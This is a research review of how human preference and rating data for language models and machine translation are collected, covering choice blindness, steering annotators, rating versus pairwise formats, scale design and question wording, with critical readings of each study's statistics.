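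The annotators pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases, or 9%. Psychologists call this failure choice blindness. In the original experiment, people noticed 13% of swaps between photographs of faces. One of Wu's annotators saw two answers about why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and chose the one that explained the link to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet. The annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

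Wu concludes that the way developers ask for preferences shapes the preferences they record. But failing to notice a swap on a later page does not show that the first choice was arbitrary. The annotators saw both answers when they chose, but only one when they explained their choice. They may have forgotten the details, trusted the page or preferred not to complain. Nine people who reported no swaps during the task described them in a questionnaire afterwards.

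Suppose an annotator checks the planet question, chooses Mercury, and then sees the Venus answer swapped in on the next page. The annotator might write that the Venus answer is clear and gives a distance in kilometers. This explanation would be worthless, but the original choice would still be correct, and an ordinary RLHF project would have recorded that choice without a swap.

The explanations suggest that annotators had reasons for some of their choices. Wu used language models to classify the explanations and checked the results by hand. In the swapped cases, the explanation matched the annotator's original choice 34.5% of the time, matched the swapped answer 21% of the time, and was too vague to match either 35.5% of the time. The 21% is a problem for projects that use written explanations as a quality check, because it shows that an annotator can write a plausible explanation for an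 answer they rejected moments earlier.

Wu did not ask for the first choices again, so the experiment cannot establish whether they were stable. Many may have been close calls, since the annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Wu also cites stronger evidence from other researchers, who found that swapping people's choices changed which faces they chose later and, in a study of political attitudes, how they intended to vote. The swaps in those experiments do seem to have altered the preferences themselves, but the participants were not judging model outputs.

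### Where one answer is clearly better

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that the standard model can work well where one answer is clearly better. It requires annotators who understand the question the same way, already have stable views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. The planet question could come close to meeting these conditions if annotators had time to check the facts, but the prompt about the dead dog probably would not.

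Clear quality doesn't guarantee a stable score, however. Eight of the 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM involved factual questions, and one annotator scored the same accurate answer about geocaching 89 one time and 15 another. But these were absolute ratings of single answers, so an annotator whose scores vary this much might still choose a correct answer over a wrong one every time.

A defender of the standard model could also add terms for individual annotators and prompts, just as a term for side can correct for a preference for the left-hand answer. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that this would treat different problems as the same. A non-attitude contains no information about what someone values, while a constructed preference contains information that may hold only for one wording. A developer who used several wordings could add a term for wording and estimate how much each one shifts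 the choices. For the prompt about the dead dog, this might show that one wording favors sympathy and another favors advice, but it would not show whether annotators should be thinking about sympathy or advice.

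## The case for designing the task to steer how annotators judge

Some researchers think the developer should decide how annotators judge and design the task around that decision. Most of them work in human-computer interaction or in reward learning, which tries to infer what people value from the choices they make. They argue that if wording, layout and instructions always influence judgments, a developer who ignores them still influences annotators but doesn't know in which direction.

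Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, complains that alignment researchers often treat the interface as an implementation detail. One of Shi's examples of deliberate design is DxHF, which gives annotators a clearer view of two answers by breaking them into separate claims and linking the ones that match. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, go further and try to change the rule people use to choose.

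### Two rules for comparing paths

Their experiments used not text but a simple game in which a van drives around a grid of streets. The van loses a point for each move on ordinary road, earns a point back for driving over a coin, and earns 50 points for reaching the goal, which ends the game. Coins stay in place, so the van can collect the same one again. Participants learned these values and then compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long.

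They could compare the paths in two ways. The partial return of a path is the number of points the van collects along it. The regret is the number of points the van gives up by not making the best possible moves:

regret = best total from the start - (points collected on the path + best total from where the path ends)

Suppose the van starts six moves from the goal, with a coin one step behind it. The best total from the start is 50 - 6 = 44. Path A heads straight for the goal. Path B goes back onto the coin, returns to the start, and goes onto the coin again.

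| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Points collected in three moves (partial return) | -3 | -1 |
| Moves still needed to reach the goal | 3 | 7 |
| Best total from where the path ends | 47 | 43 |
| Regret | 44 - (-3 + 47) = 0 | 44 - (-1 + 43) = 2 |

Path B is two points better on partial return, and path A is two points better on regret. If these differences replace a - b in the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who judges by partial return picks B 88% of the time, and someone who judges by regret picks A just as often.

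A developer who assumes the wrong rule will draw the wrong conclusions. Suppose a participant picks A because B wastes time, but the developer's algorithm uses partial return. Both paths have three moves and differ only in the coins, so the algorithm can fit the choice only by giving coins a negative value.

Most RLHF work assumes that people choose by partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found that regret predicts people's choices better. A developer could switch to a formula based on regret, but partial return is simpler to work with and more research builds on it. Knox and colleagues also raised the possibility that the interface could nudge people towards whichever rule the developer wants.

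### Three ways to steer the choice

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to three groups. They steered one group towards partial return and another towards regret, and used the third as a control.

In the first experiment, participants saw each path's partial return or regret next to it but were not told to use the number. A real project could not do this, because the developer would already have to know the point values. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practiced on pairs of paths with feedback. The partial return group, for example, was told that the van looking likely to score more later was not a reason to choose a path. In the third, only the question changed. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects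 better decision-making?"

The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that rule.

| Experiment | People per group | Matched partial return | Matched regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
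| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing the numbers had a large effect in both directions. Changing the question moved people about 10 points towards partial return and had no clear effect on regret. The 10-point shift was statistically significant, but the tests treated the more than 400 choices in each group as independent, even though only nine people made them. The group's figure would also have risen from 55% to 65% if two of the nine had followed partial return on every pair and the other seven had behaved like the control group.

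The training results are harder to interpret because the trained groups also got a different question. The partial return group had to say which path had the highest "score so far", which is a sum, not a preference. The team also excluded and replaced people who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. They excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial return group, and only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining participants may have differed in more than their training.

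Training is most useful if it carries over to new tasks, since a developer who already knew the right point values for a task would not need people's choices. In the follow-up, participants trained on the van game and then judged paths in a space game with different point values. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue was the reason. The regret group found it harder to stay focused (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and felt less able to work out the quantity they had learned. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group's choices already matched regret 73% of the time.

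Rewording a question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, the team wrote a question to favor a third rule, which gives a path credit for lucky outcomes as well as good decisions. The question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", shifted choices significantly towards regret instead.

The team then used the choices to estimate the point values and checked how well a van would play if it followed the estimates. In most comparisons, the steered choices led to near-perfect play more often than the control group's did. Training in partial return, however, made people's choices fit the formula much better but produced worse estimates than the control group's. The team's explanation is that this formula requires pairs in which one path ends the game early, and the participants had judged too few of them.

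### Manufactured agreement

One could object that the researchers made the data fit the formula by telling people to follow it. After training, three-quarters of the choices matched partial return, but this doesn't show that people think partial return is a good way to judge paths. The researchers also asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The partial return group averaged 4.2 and the regret group 6.3. A developer who saw only the choices couldn't tell that people had these doubts.

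In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) make a related complaint about RLHF for language models. They argue that developers tell annotators in advance what counts as good behavior and then filter out or merge the annotators' disagreements, so the training data reflect a narrow set of values. Serena Booth also co-wrote the van study.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't change a person's reward function, meaning the value the person places on each outcome. They change only how the person turns those values into a choice. In the example above, someone might pick path A when asked which path they prefer and path B when asked about immediate outcomes, but a coin is worth one point to them in both cases. Both answers are consistent with that value if the developer uses the formula that goes with each question. The researchers also suggest collecting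 both kinds of judgment, because they contain different information. An algorithm can learn from partial return that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from regret that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

This reply is convincing for the van game, where the researchers taught everyone the point values and could check the estimates against them, but less so for open-ended text.

The two rules, judging by points and judging by regret, usually agree when annotators compare single answers. If two paths start in the same place and both run to the end of the game, no later moves remain to be counted, and the path with more points always has less regret. A single answer to a prompt is like a finished game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that most RLHF for language models compares single answers, and they expect their methods to be more useful for longer tasks. The difference between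 the rules could matter, for example, if annotators had to judge an AI agent's half-finished work.

A developer could still steer annotators in other ways, such as by giving them examples of good answers. But nobody has taught annotators how many points sympathy is worth. If examples of practical advice lead more of them to choose the practical reply about the dead dog, the examples may have changed only how annotators expressed a value they already held. Or, as Ghafouri and colleagues would suspect, annotators may have had no fixed reward function, and the examples may have supplied the value.

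Steering is easier to defend on the planet question, where a developer could tell annotators to compare average distances instead of closest approaches, and could then check the effect against gold labels.

In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose a different test, which does not require a known reward function. Three groups of 46 people compared a faster drive by a simulated self-driving car with a more cautious one. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, one watched it crash, and one saw no video. Those who had seen the crash favored caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

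The better choice depends on how well the car drives, since a fast route is dangerous for a car that often makes mistakes. Dandekar and colleagues therefore count a video as "truthful calibration" if it is representative of the car's behavior, and as manipulation if someone picked it to mislead. A developer could apply the same test to text by showing annotators a representative sample of a chatbot's errors before they judge its answers. But the test would not help in the dead dog case, because examples of sympathetic replies and examples of practical ones could both be truthful and might still push annotators in opposite directions.

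### Whose judgment the annotator is giving

Coyne argues that developers need to decide what role annotators are playing before they can design the task. He distinguishes three roles:

- In the extension role, the annotator is a proxy for the designers and tries to answer as they would.
- In the evidence role, the annotator is a witness. The testimony may be about a fact or about what a community thinks.
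- In the authority role, the annotator represents the public. The judgment counts because of whom the annotators represent, even if there is no correct answer.

Giving annotators worked examples and correcting their mistakes can be good practice or can distort their judgments, depending on their role. For annotators who serve as the developer's proxies, it is good training. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to "our preferences", and they screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. For witnesses to a fact, the training helps only if the corrections are right. A trainer who wrongly believes that Venus is the nearest planet to Earth on average would raise both agreement and the error rate. For representatives of the public, corrections defeat the purpose, and Coyne lists calibration through worked examples among the practices that suppress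 their independence.

On this account, the participants in the van game were close to proxies. The designers had already decided what everything was worth, so there was no independent public opinion to distort.

The wording of the question can also suggest a role. Coyne's examples include "Which best fits company policy?" for proxies, "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" for witnesses, and "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" for representatives. If annotators answered these questions differently, one set of answers would not have to be a distorted version of another, because the questions are about different things. Coyne did not test whether these wordings suggest the intended roles to annotators.

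Many instructions leave unclear what role annotators should take. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying by whose standards. One annotator might apply OpenAI's standards, while another might apply their own. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators often disagree. If so, telling them which role to take would raise agreement because they would be applying the same standards.

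Coyne would choose the annotators' role according to the question. They would serve as witnesses to a fact when judging whether a medication dose is correct, and as evidence of community standards when judging whether it is offensive to repeat a word from a popular song. They would act as representatives of the public when deciding whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. Coyne thinks this last role requires the annotators to be a random or representative sample and the developer to agree to follow their decision, so few existing groups of annotators could fill it.

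He leaves matters of style mostly to the designers, since the chatbot is their product. Whether to offer the grieving friend sympathy or advice is partly a matter of style, so a developer could decide that its chatbot should offer sympathy first and train annotators to choose accordingly. But it could not then cite their agreement as evidence that the public prefers sympathy. Coyne warns that a company that presents steered judgments as independent can appear to share responsibility for its model's harms while keeping most of the control.

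## Do ratings and pairwise comparisons give the same answer?

Developers must choose whether annotators score answers one at a time or compare them in pairs. If annotators hold stable opinions, the choice should hardly matter, because an answer they would score 6 should also beat one they would score 4. People had already failed this kind of consistency test when judging gambles. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) ran a similar test with language model outputs in *Peering Through Preferences*.

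### Ties and reversals

Bansal and colleagues had annotators judge 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One group of 13 people scored answers individually from 1 to 7. A different group of 13 saw the answers in pairs and chose A, B or "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". Both groups were told to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, using the same guidelines. The researchers pooled three people's judgments for each item. They then converted the ratings into pairwise verdicts, with the higher-rated answer winning and equal ratings counting as a tie.

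The two formats gave different verdicts for 59.4% of the pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but in its tables that is the figure for GPT-3.5, a language model that also judged in both formats.) Most of these differences were mild, with one format producing a tie and the other a winner (45.0% of all pairs). The formats produced opposite winners for only 14.2% of all pairs, or about a quarter of the differences. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time.

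Ratings produce ties easily. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, and people gave many of them a perfect 7. Suppose an annotator gives both replies to the prompt about the dead dog a 6, but picks the sympathetic one when they appear side by side. These judgments count as inconsistent, although they don't contradict each other.

Some of the remaining differences are ordinary disagreement, since different people used each format. To measure agreement within the pairwise format, Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choice with the majority of three others. They gave a full point for the same verdict and half a point if only one side declared a tie, and the average was 62.7%. Scoring ratings against choices in the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so the two formats matched each other about as well as people using the same format did. If the format had no effect, they should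 have matched better, because both sets of verdicts pooled three people, while the baseline had a single person on one side. The format may therefore have had some effect, but many of the differences would probably have appeared if a second group had repeated the pairwise task.

GPT-3.5 judged 42,000 pairs in both formats, so differences between people can't explain its results. Its verdicts differed between formats for 58% of the pairs, but it picked opposite winners for only 8.9%. In the other disagreements, one format produced a tie. Many of its ties arose because Bansal and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order.

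A few annotators explained their judgments, and their reasons suggest that people may look for different things in each format. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people and set a long list of rules. Neither answer followed them all. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the longer one, and one of them called the other "kind of boring in comparison". The people who rated each answer on its own checked it against the rules, and they gave the longer answer a 2 and the other a 4. It is unclear how general this is. The paper's abstract describes the opposite case, in which people favored the denser answer when rating and the more accurate one when comparing.

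### Models that do better in one format

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the format used for training affects which model looks best. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise choices. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and the researchers selected the one each reward model scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate of a randomly chosen Alpaca answer.

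| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Absolute rating | +5.0 | +4.3 |

A developer who evaluated with pairwise comparisons would conclude that training on choices works twice as well as training on ratings, while one who evaluated with ratings would see no real difference. The human data support Bansal and colleagues' claim that each evaluation format favors the matching training format for pairwise comparisons, but not for ratings. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 0.7-point advantage for ratings could easily be chance. Even the 5.9-point advantage for choices is only about twice its standard error.

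The pattern is clearer when GPT-3.5 is the judge. In a version of the experiment with a different type of reward model, the model trained on ratings beat the one trained on comparisons by 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 gave ratings, but lost by 43.9% to 47.3% when GPT-3.5 made comparisons. The reversal also appeared when the researchers converted the ratings to pairs and trained both reward models with the same formula.

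However, GPT-3.5 had also supplied all the feedback used to train the reward models, because the human dataset was too small. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's ratings might have learned which responses GPT-3.5 rates highly. The experiment therefore does not show whether human ratings and human choices would train different models.

Wang and colleagues had enough human data in *HelpSteer2-Preference* to compare ratings with pairwise choices. They tested reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0 and the best trained only on choices scored 92.7, so neither format had a clear advantage on this test. Training the ratings model further on choices raised its score to 93.7.

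### Closer agreement in later studies

The same dataset shows a much closer match between ratings and choices. Annotators saw two answers together, rated each on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, and then said which was better and by how much. The gap between the two helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The helpfulness ratings differed by three or four points in 93.4% of the strongest preferences.

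This design makes agreement likely, because an annotator who has just given A a 4 and B a 2 would have to contradict those ratings to choose B. Keeping only the three most similar judgments of each pair also removed much of the disagreement that Bansal and colleagues left in.

Wang and colleagues found a consistent preference for one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. They take this as evidence that comparisons reveal differences that a five-point scale misses. That is plausible, but annotators had no tie option, so random choices could also register as preferences. If annotators saw no difference and clicked "slightly better" for either answer at random, all three would agree 25% of the time in a group of three, and at least three would agree 62.5% of the time in a group of four. In a group of five, at least three would always agree, so the three most similar judgments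 would always show a preference. Each pair had three to five annotators, so 45.5% is within the range that random choices could produce.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same people use both formats, which removed a weakness of the Bansal study. After an hour of training, 33 graduate students judged 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset, with two students judging each pair. They rated each answer on its own from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a different order, compared the answers in each pair by choosing A, B or neither.

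| Outcome | Bansal and colleagues, people | Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Dsouza and Kovatchev, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% | 60% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% | 28% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% | 12% |

The students picked opposite winners in the two formats for 12% of pairs. Two students using the same format disagreed on the winner slightly more often, for 14% of pairs with ratings and 19% with comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things. Their experiment can't establish this because no student repeated a task in the same format, and someone who rated the same answers twice might also have reversed 12% of the verdicts.

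They also found that the pairs students strongly disagreed about in one format overlapped by only about a quarter with those in the other. They infer that which pairs are hard to judge depends more on the format than on the answers. But with just two people judging each pair, a strong disagreement can easily depend on who they were, and then the overlap would be low even if the format had no effect.

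In the study, people agreed more when giving ratings (0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when making pairwise comparisons (0.43). This counts against a common reason for preferring comparisons, the belief that people find them easier and agree more.

### Seeing both answers at once

The table suggests that ties account for most of the gap between the Bansal study and the student study. The students had many fewer one-sided ties, but almost as many reversals. Training, and using the same people for both formats, may have helped, but the studies differed in too many other ways to be sure.

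Ratings and choices probably also disagree more often when two answers are close in quality, because a small difference in how someone reads an answer is then more likely to change which one they prefer. All of Bansal's answers came from one model, so many were similar in quality. The average rating gap was 1.58 points when ratings and choices favored the same answer, and 1.28 when they favored different ones.

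The formats also differ in what annotators can see. Someone who rates the Venus answer alone may find it clear and have no reason to doubt it, but seeing the Mercury answer beside it gives them a reason to check. Bansal and colleagues collected a third set of judgments, in which annotators saw both answers on the screen and scored each from 1 to 7. These verdicts differed from those based on separate ratings for 58% of the pairs. The scale was the same, so it can't explain the difference, but the display or ordinary disagreement could.

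*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the display more carefully, using translations. Professional translators judged ten Japanese versions of each English text, one by a human and nine by machine translation systems, including Gemini and Claude models. They marked errors as minor or major, then scored each translation from 0% to 100%. The number of translations on each screen varied from one to four, but the instructions and scale stayed the same.

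Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing annotators three translations at once. When translations appeared one at a time, two annotators' scores for the same translation differed by 20 points on average. With three on the screen, the difference was 17 points, and the time per passage fell from 78 to 54 seconds. With four, the difference rose to 19 points.

The display also affected the ranking. The human translation came fifth when translations appeared singly and third when three or four appeared together. The change in points was modest, from 0.6 behind the fourth-placed system in the single display to 2.4 ahead of it in the display of three. There were no gold labels to show which ranking was right. Showing translations together can also introduce error, because a translation might look worse next to a good one. Zouhar and colleagues found that a stronger neighbor lowered a translation's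 score by about half a point.

### How many points the scale should have

Developers who choose absolute ratings also have to choose a scale. A longer scale lets annotators record smaller differences, but they may use it less consistently.

*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) reports that when people judged machine-written news summaries, scores varied more between annotators on a five-point scale than on a three-point one. The paper gives no figures, and a longer scale increases the variance even if nobody's opinion changes. If every 1, 2 and 3 became a 1, 3 and 5, the gaps between annotators would double and the variance would quadruple, but people would agree as much as before. A fair comparison would require dividing the variance between annotators by the variance between summaries.

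Chaganty and colleagues did use that ratio to compare ratings of overall quality with editing, in which annotators corrected each summary and the amount of editing was the score. The ratio was 1.00 for ratings and 0.36 for editing, but editing cost about $0.40 per summary and rating about $0.15. The price of one edit would buy 2.7 ratings on average, and if annotators' errors are independent, averaging those would reduce the ratio for ratings to about 0.37. Editing therefore has almost no advantage at equal cost. Chaganty and colleagues also warn that changing the task changes what it measures. A summary with one badly wrong word needs little editing but might deserve a low rating.

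Annotators can also pick their own numbers, using a method called magnitude estimation. They see a reference text with a given value, such as 100, and score other texts relative to it, so an output that seems half as good gets 50. Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) compared magnitude estimation with other formats in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*. For each format, a separate group of 40 people judged chatbot replies to 50 Reddit conversations. The table shows how consistent their scores were, where 1 is perfect.

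| Format | Readability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Magnitude estimation, reference always worth 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Magnitude estimation, reference value from a formula | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Ranking from best to worst | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Magnitude estimation with a fixed reference looks best, although the 0.95 is the only one of these eight figures that did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. The reference may also have made the scores less valid. The researchers wanted to measure readability and coherence separately, but the correlation between them rose from 0.10 on the six-point scale to 0.79 with the fixed reference. Annotators may have formed one impression of how each reply compared with the reference and used it for both questions. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, which would mean that annotators agreed more because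 they all started from the same number.

A newer study, *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024), found no general advantage for continuous scales. The researchers had people judge how positive 100 product reviews were, collecting ten judgments per review in each format. The reviews were written by customers, not language models. Consistency was 0.74 for a seven-point scale, 0.74 for a slider and 0.64 for a blank line that annotators clicked on. Judgments in all three formats had correlations of 0.88 with the customers' star ratings. Splitting the question into one scale for positive feelings and one for negative feelings lowered consistency to 0.60 for the seven-point scale and 0.65 for the slider.

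Describing what the numbers mean may help more than adding or removing them. Zouhar and colleagues compared an older slider with a scale that moved in steps of 5% and had a description for each range. A score from 65% to 80%, for example, meant that a translation needed only light proofreading. The average difference between two annotators fell from 15.9 points with the slider to 13.4 with the new scale. But the new version also had clearer guidelines and a tutorial, which may explain part of the drop. The rankings were no more stable than before.

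### Picking the best and worst of four

Best-worst scaling combines features of ratings and comparisons. Annotators see four items and pick the best and the worst. If they pick A as best and D as worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C beat D. These two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. An item's score is the percentage of times annotators picked it as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst.

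*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared the two methods on 3,207 English words and short phrases rather than model outputs. People judged how positive each term was, using either best-worst scaling or a nine-point scale, with the same number of annotations for each method. The researchers then randomly split each method's annotations in half and ranked the terms separately from each half. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings.

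The overall difference is small because each term had many annotations. With best-worst scaling, the researchers needed only 30% as many annotations to reach 0.95. The difference was much larger for awkward phrases. For positive phrases that contain a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 with best-worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. The two formats ranked terms similarly overall, but their scores for these phrases were essentially unrelated. Language model answers are longer and more complicated than these phrases, so the differences might be even larger for them, but the experiment did not test that.

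Kiritchenko and Mohammad also had some people rate the same terms twice, minutes to days apart. The rating changed 37% of the time, and those changes averaged 1.27 points. They had no equivalent figure for best-worst scaling.

Using fewer annotations may not save working time. Judging four items takes longer than rating one, and Han and colleagues cite an estimate that best-worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as sorting items into categories. If the same were true here, 30% as many annotations would take 0.3 × 4.5 = 1.35 times as long. For chatbot answers of several paragraphs, annotators would also have to keep four of them in mind. In Santhanam and Shaikh's experiment, where people ranked three chatbot replies, the rankings were no more consistent than ratings on the six-point scale.

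### Machine translation and the choice of judges

Machine translation researchers have the most experience with these choices, because they have run a public evaluation every year since 2006 at WMT, a machine translation conference. They used five-point scales at first, official rankings from 2008 to 2016, and then scores from 0 to 100.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark every error in translations from the 2020 evaluation. A major error usually added 5 points and a minor one 1 point, so a sentence with one major and two minor errors scored 7, and lower scores were better. They also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rate the translations from 0 to 6. The table shows where some of the ten Chinese-to-English translations ranked. The original evaluation ranked only nine of them.

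| Translation | Original WMT scores | Crowd, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The original evaluation ranked a human translation last and put a system that professionals ranked ninth in second place. The professionals produced almost the same order with a simple scale as they did by marking errors. Changing the judges made a much larger difference than changing the task. However, the professionals gave three ratings per sentence and the crowd only one, so some of the crowd's errors may have been random. The crowd's average scores were also close together, all between 4.83 and 5.11.

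But some of those errors would not average out. For Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers had compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original, which disadvantages good but freer translations. In the English-to-German evaluation, one human translation deliberately paraphrased as much as possible. It came last in the original scores, but both groups of professionals ranked it third. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found the same preference.

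The two professional formats put the systems in nearly the same order but agreed less on individual sentences, where the rank correlation between them was only about 0.5. Differences on single sentences can cancel out over 2,000 sentences. A leaderboard might therefore look the same with either format, but a reward model's training data would be quite different because it consists of individual judgments.

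WMT has since adopted a compromise called Error Span Annotation, the method that Zouhar and colleagues built on. Annotators mark errors and their severity, but don't have to classify the errors by type, and then give an overall score. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports that WMT used this method in 2025. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that WMT used it again in 2026, when annotators marked 561,481 errors in translations from 48 systems and called 49.1% of the errors major. The title of the organizers' account, "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale" (cited in *Pearmut*, 2026, a paper on annotation software), suggests that annotators now see several translations together.

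Other translation researchers still use pairwise comparisons but ask about one quality at a time. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three annotators compare translations into Chinese for faithfulness, fluency, style and overall quality. Agreement ranged from 0.57 for style to 0.81 for faithfulness. They believe agreement was this high because comparing translations on a named quality is easier than giving an absolute score, but they did not collect scores to check. The annotators declared the fewest ties on overall quality, as Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators had with chatbot answers. Someone who sees no difference in fluency can still prefer one translation for its style.

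## Does the wording of the question change the verdict?

Asking about fluency is different from asking about overall quality. Schoch and colleagues worry about subtler differences in wording, and they propose three ways a question or its instructions could favor one model.

A question can be leading, such as one that assumes sentence A is more fluent. Instructions can also reveal what the researcher hopes to find, through cues that psychologists call demand characteristics. Suppose annotators must say which of two sentences is more formal, and the developer's own model ends every sentence with a period. If the developer tells annotators that a period is more formal than an exclamation mark, they may work out which answer would please the people paying them. Examples can also act as an anchor. If a developer illustrates "formal" with sentences that happen to resemble its own model's outputs,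 annotators may judge every sentence by how closely it matches those examples.

Schoch and colleagues call their article an opinion paper, and these examples are hypothetical. The evidence they cite comes from other fields. In one study of interactive systems, people who knew which system the interviewer had developed tended to prefer it, even when it was worse.

### A different question or the same one

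The remark about periods hints at the answer the developer wants, but it also changes the question. An annotator who follows it is judging punctuation, while one who never saw it may be judging vocabulary, so they could disagree without either making a mistake. By contrast, the leading question about fluency and its neutral version ask for the same thing, so any difference the wording made would be a framing effect.

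A developer should respond differently in the two cases. If the difference is a framing effect, averaging the results from both wordings might help, much as swapping the answers' positions does, but it would remove the bias only if the wordings shift judgments by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the wordings ask different questions, the average doesn't measure anything useful. For example, if 80% of annotators call a reply truthful and 40% call it kind, the 60% average measures neither quality, and the developer has to decide which one it wants to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues deliberately changed the question when they asked about "immediate outcomes" in the van game, so the shift they found is not a framing effect in this sense.

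### What a single score leaves out

In many evaluations, people rate only how good an answer is. Hosking and colleagues studied what such a rating captures. One group of people scored 900 outputs from 1 to 5, and another group marked them for ten kinds of error. The outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four language models or by people. The researchers used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

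Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the prompt lowered it much less. A developer who looked only at overall scores might therefore choose a model that answers everything and gets some of it wrong over one that sometimes refuses.

Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect. This doesn't show that people are indifferent to harm, because annotators marked only about 0.3% of the outputs as harmful (two or three of the 900). The regression sets small contributions to zero, and an error that rare contributes little, however much people mind it.

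Annotators may have given factual errors little weight because they didn't mind them or because they didn't notice them. Hosking and colleagues told the people looking for errors to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and paid them twice as much per pair. They told the other group to use whatever criteria seemed important and to imagine how happy they would be with each answer. Someone who gave the Venus answer a 5 on that basis might have given it a 2 after looking up the planets.

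Asking about each error separately doesn't guarantee independent judgments. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. The swap made the answer irrelevant but didn't make its facts any less true, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Annotators still marked more factual errors and more self-contradictions in the swapped answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly form an overall impression, which then affects how they answer the specific questions.

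Developers can at least keep safety out of the overall score. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), reviewers rated the safety of each answer from 0 to 3 and ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and balance. An answer's helpfulness therefore could not offset its lack of safety in a single score.

### Checking for errors before giving a score

The people who looked for errors also gave each output an overall score at the end, so Hosking and colleagues could test whether the checklist changed the scores. For almost every kind of error, the errors these people marked correlated more strongly with their own overall scores than with the scores of people who never saw the checklist. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the checklist had a priming effect, meaning that it brought certain errors to mind and so influenced the later judgment.

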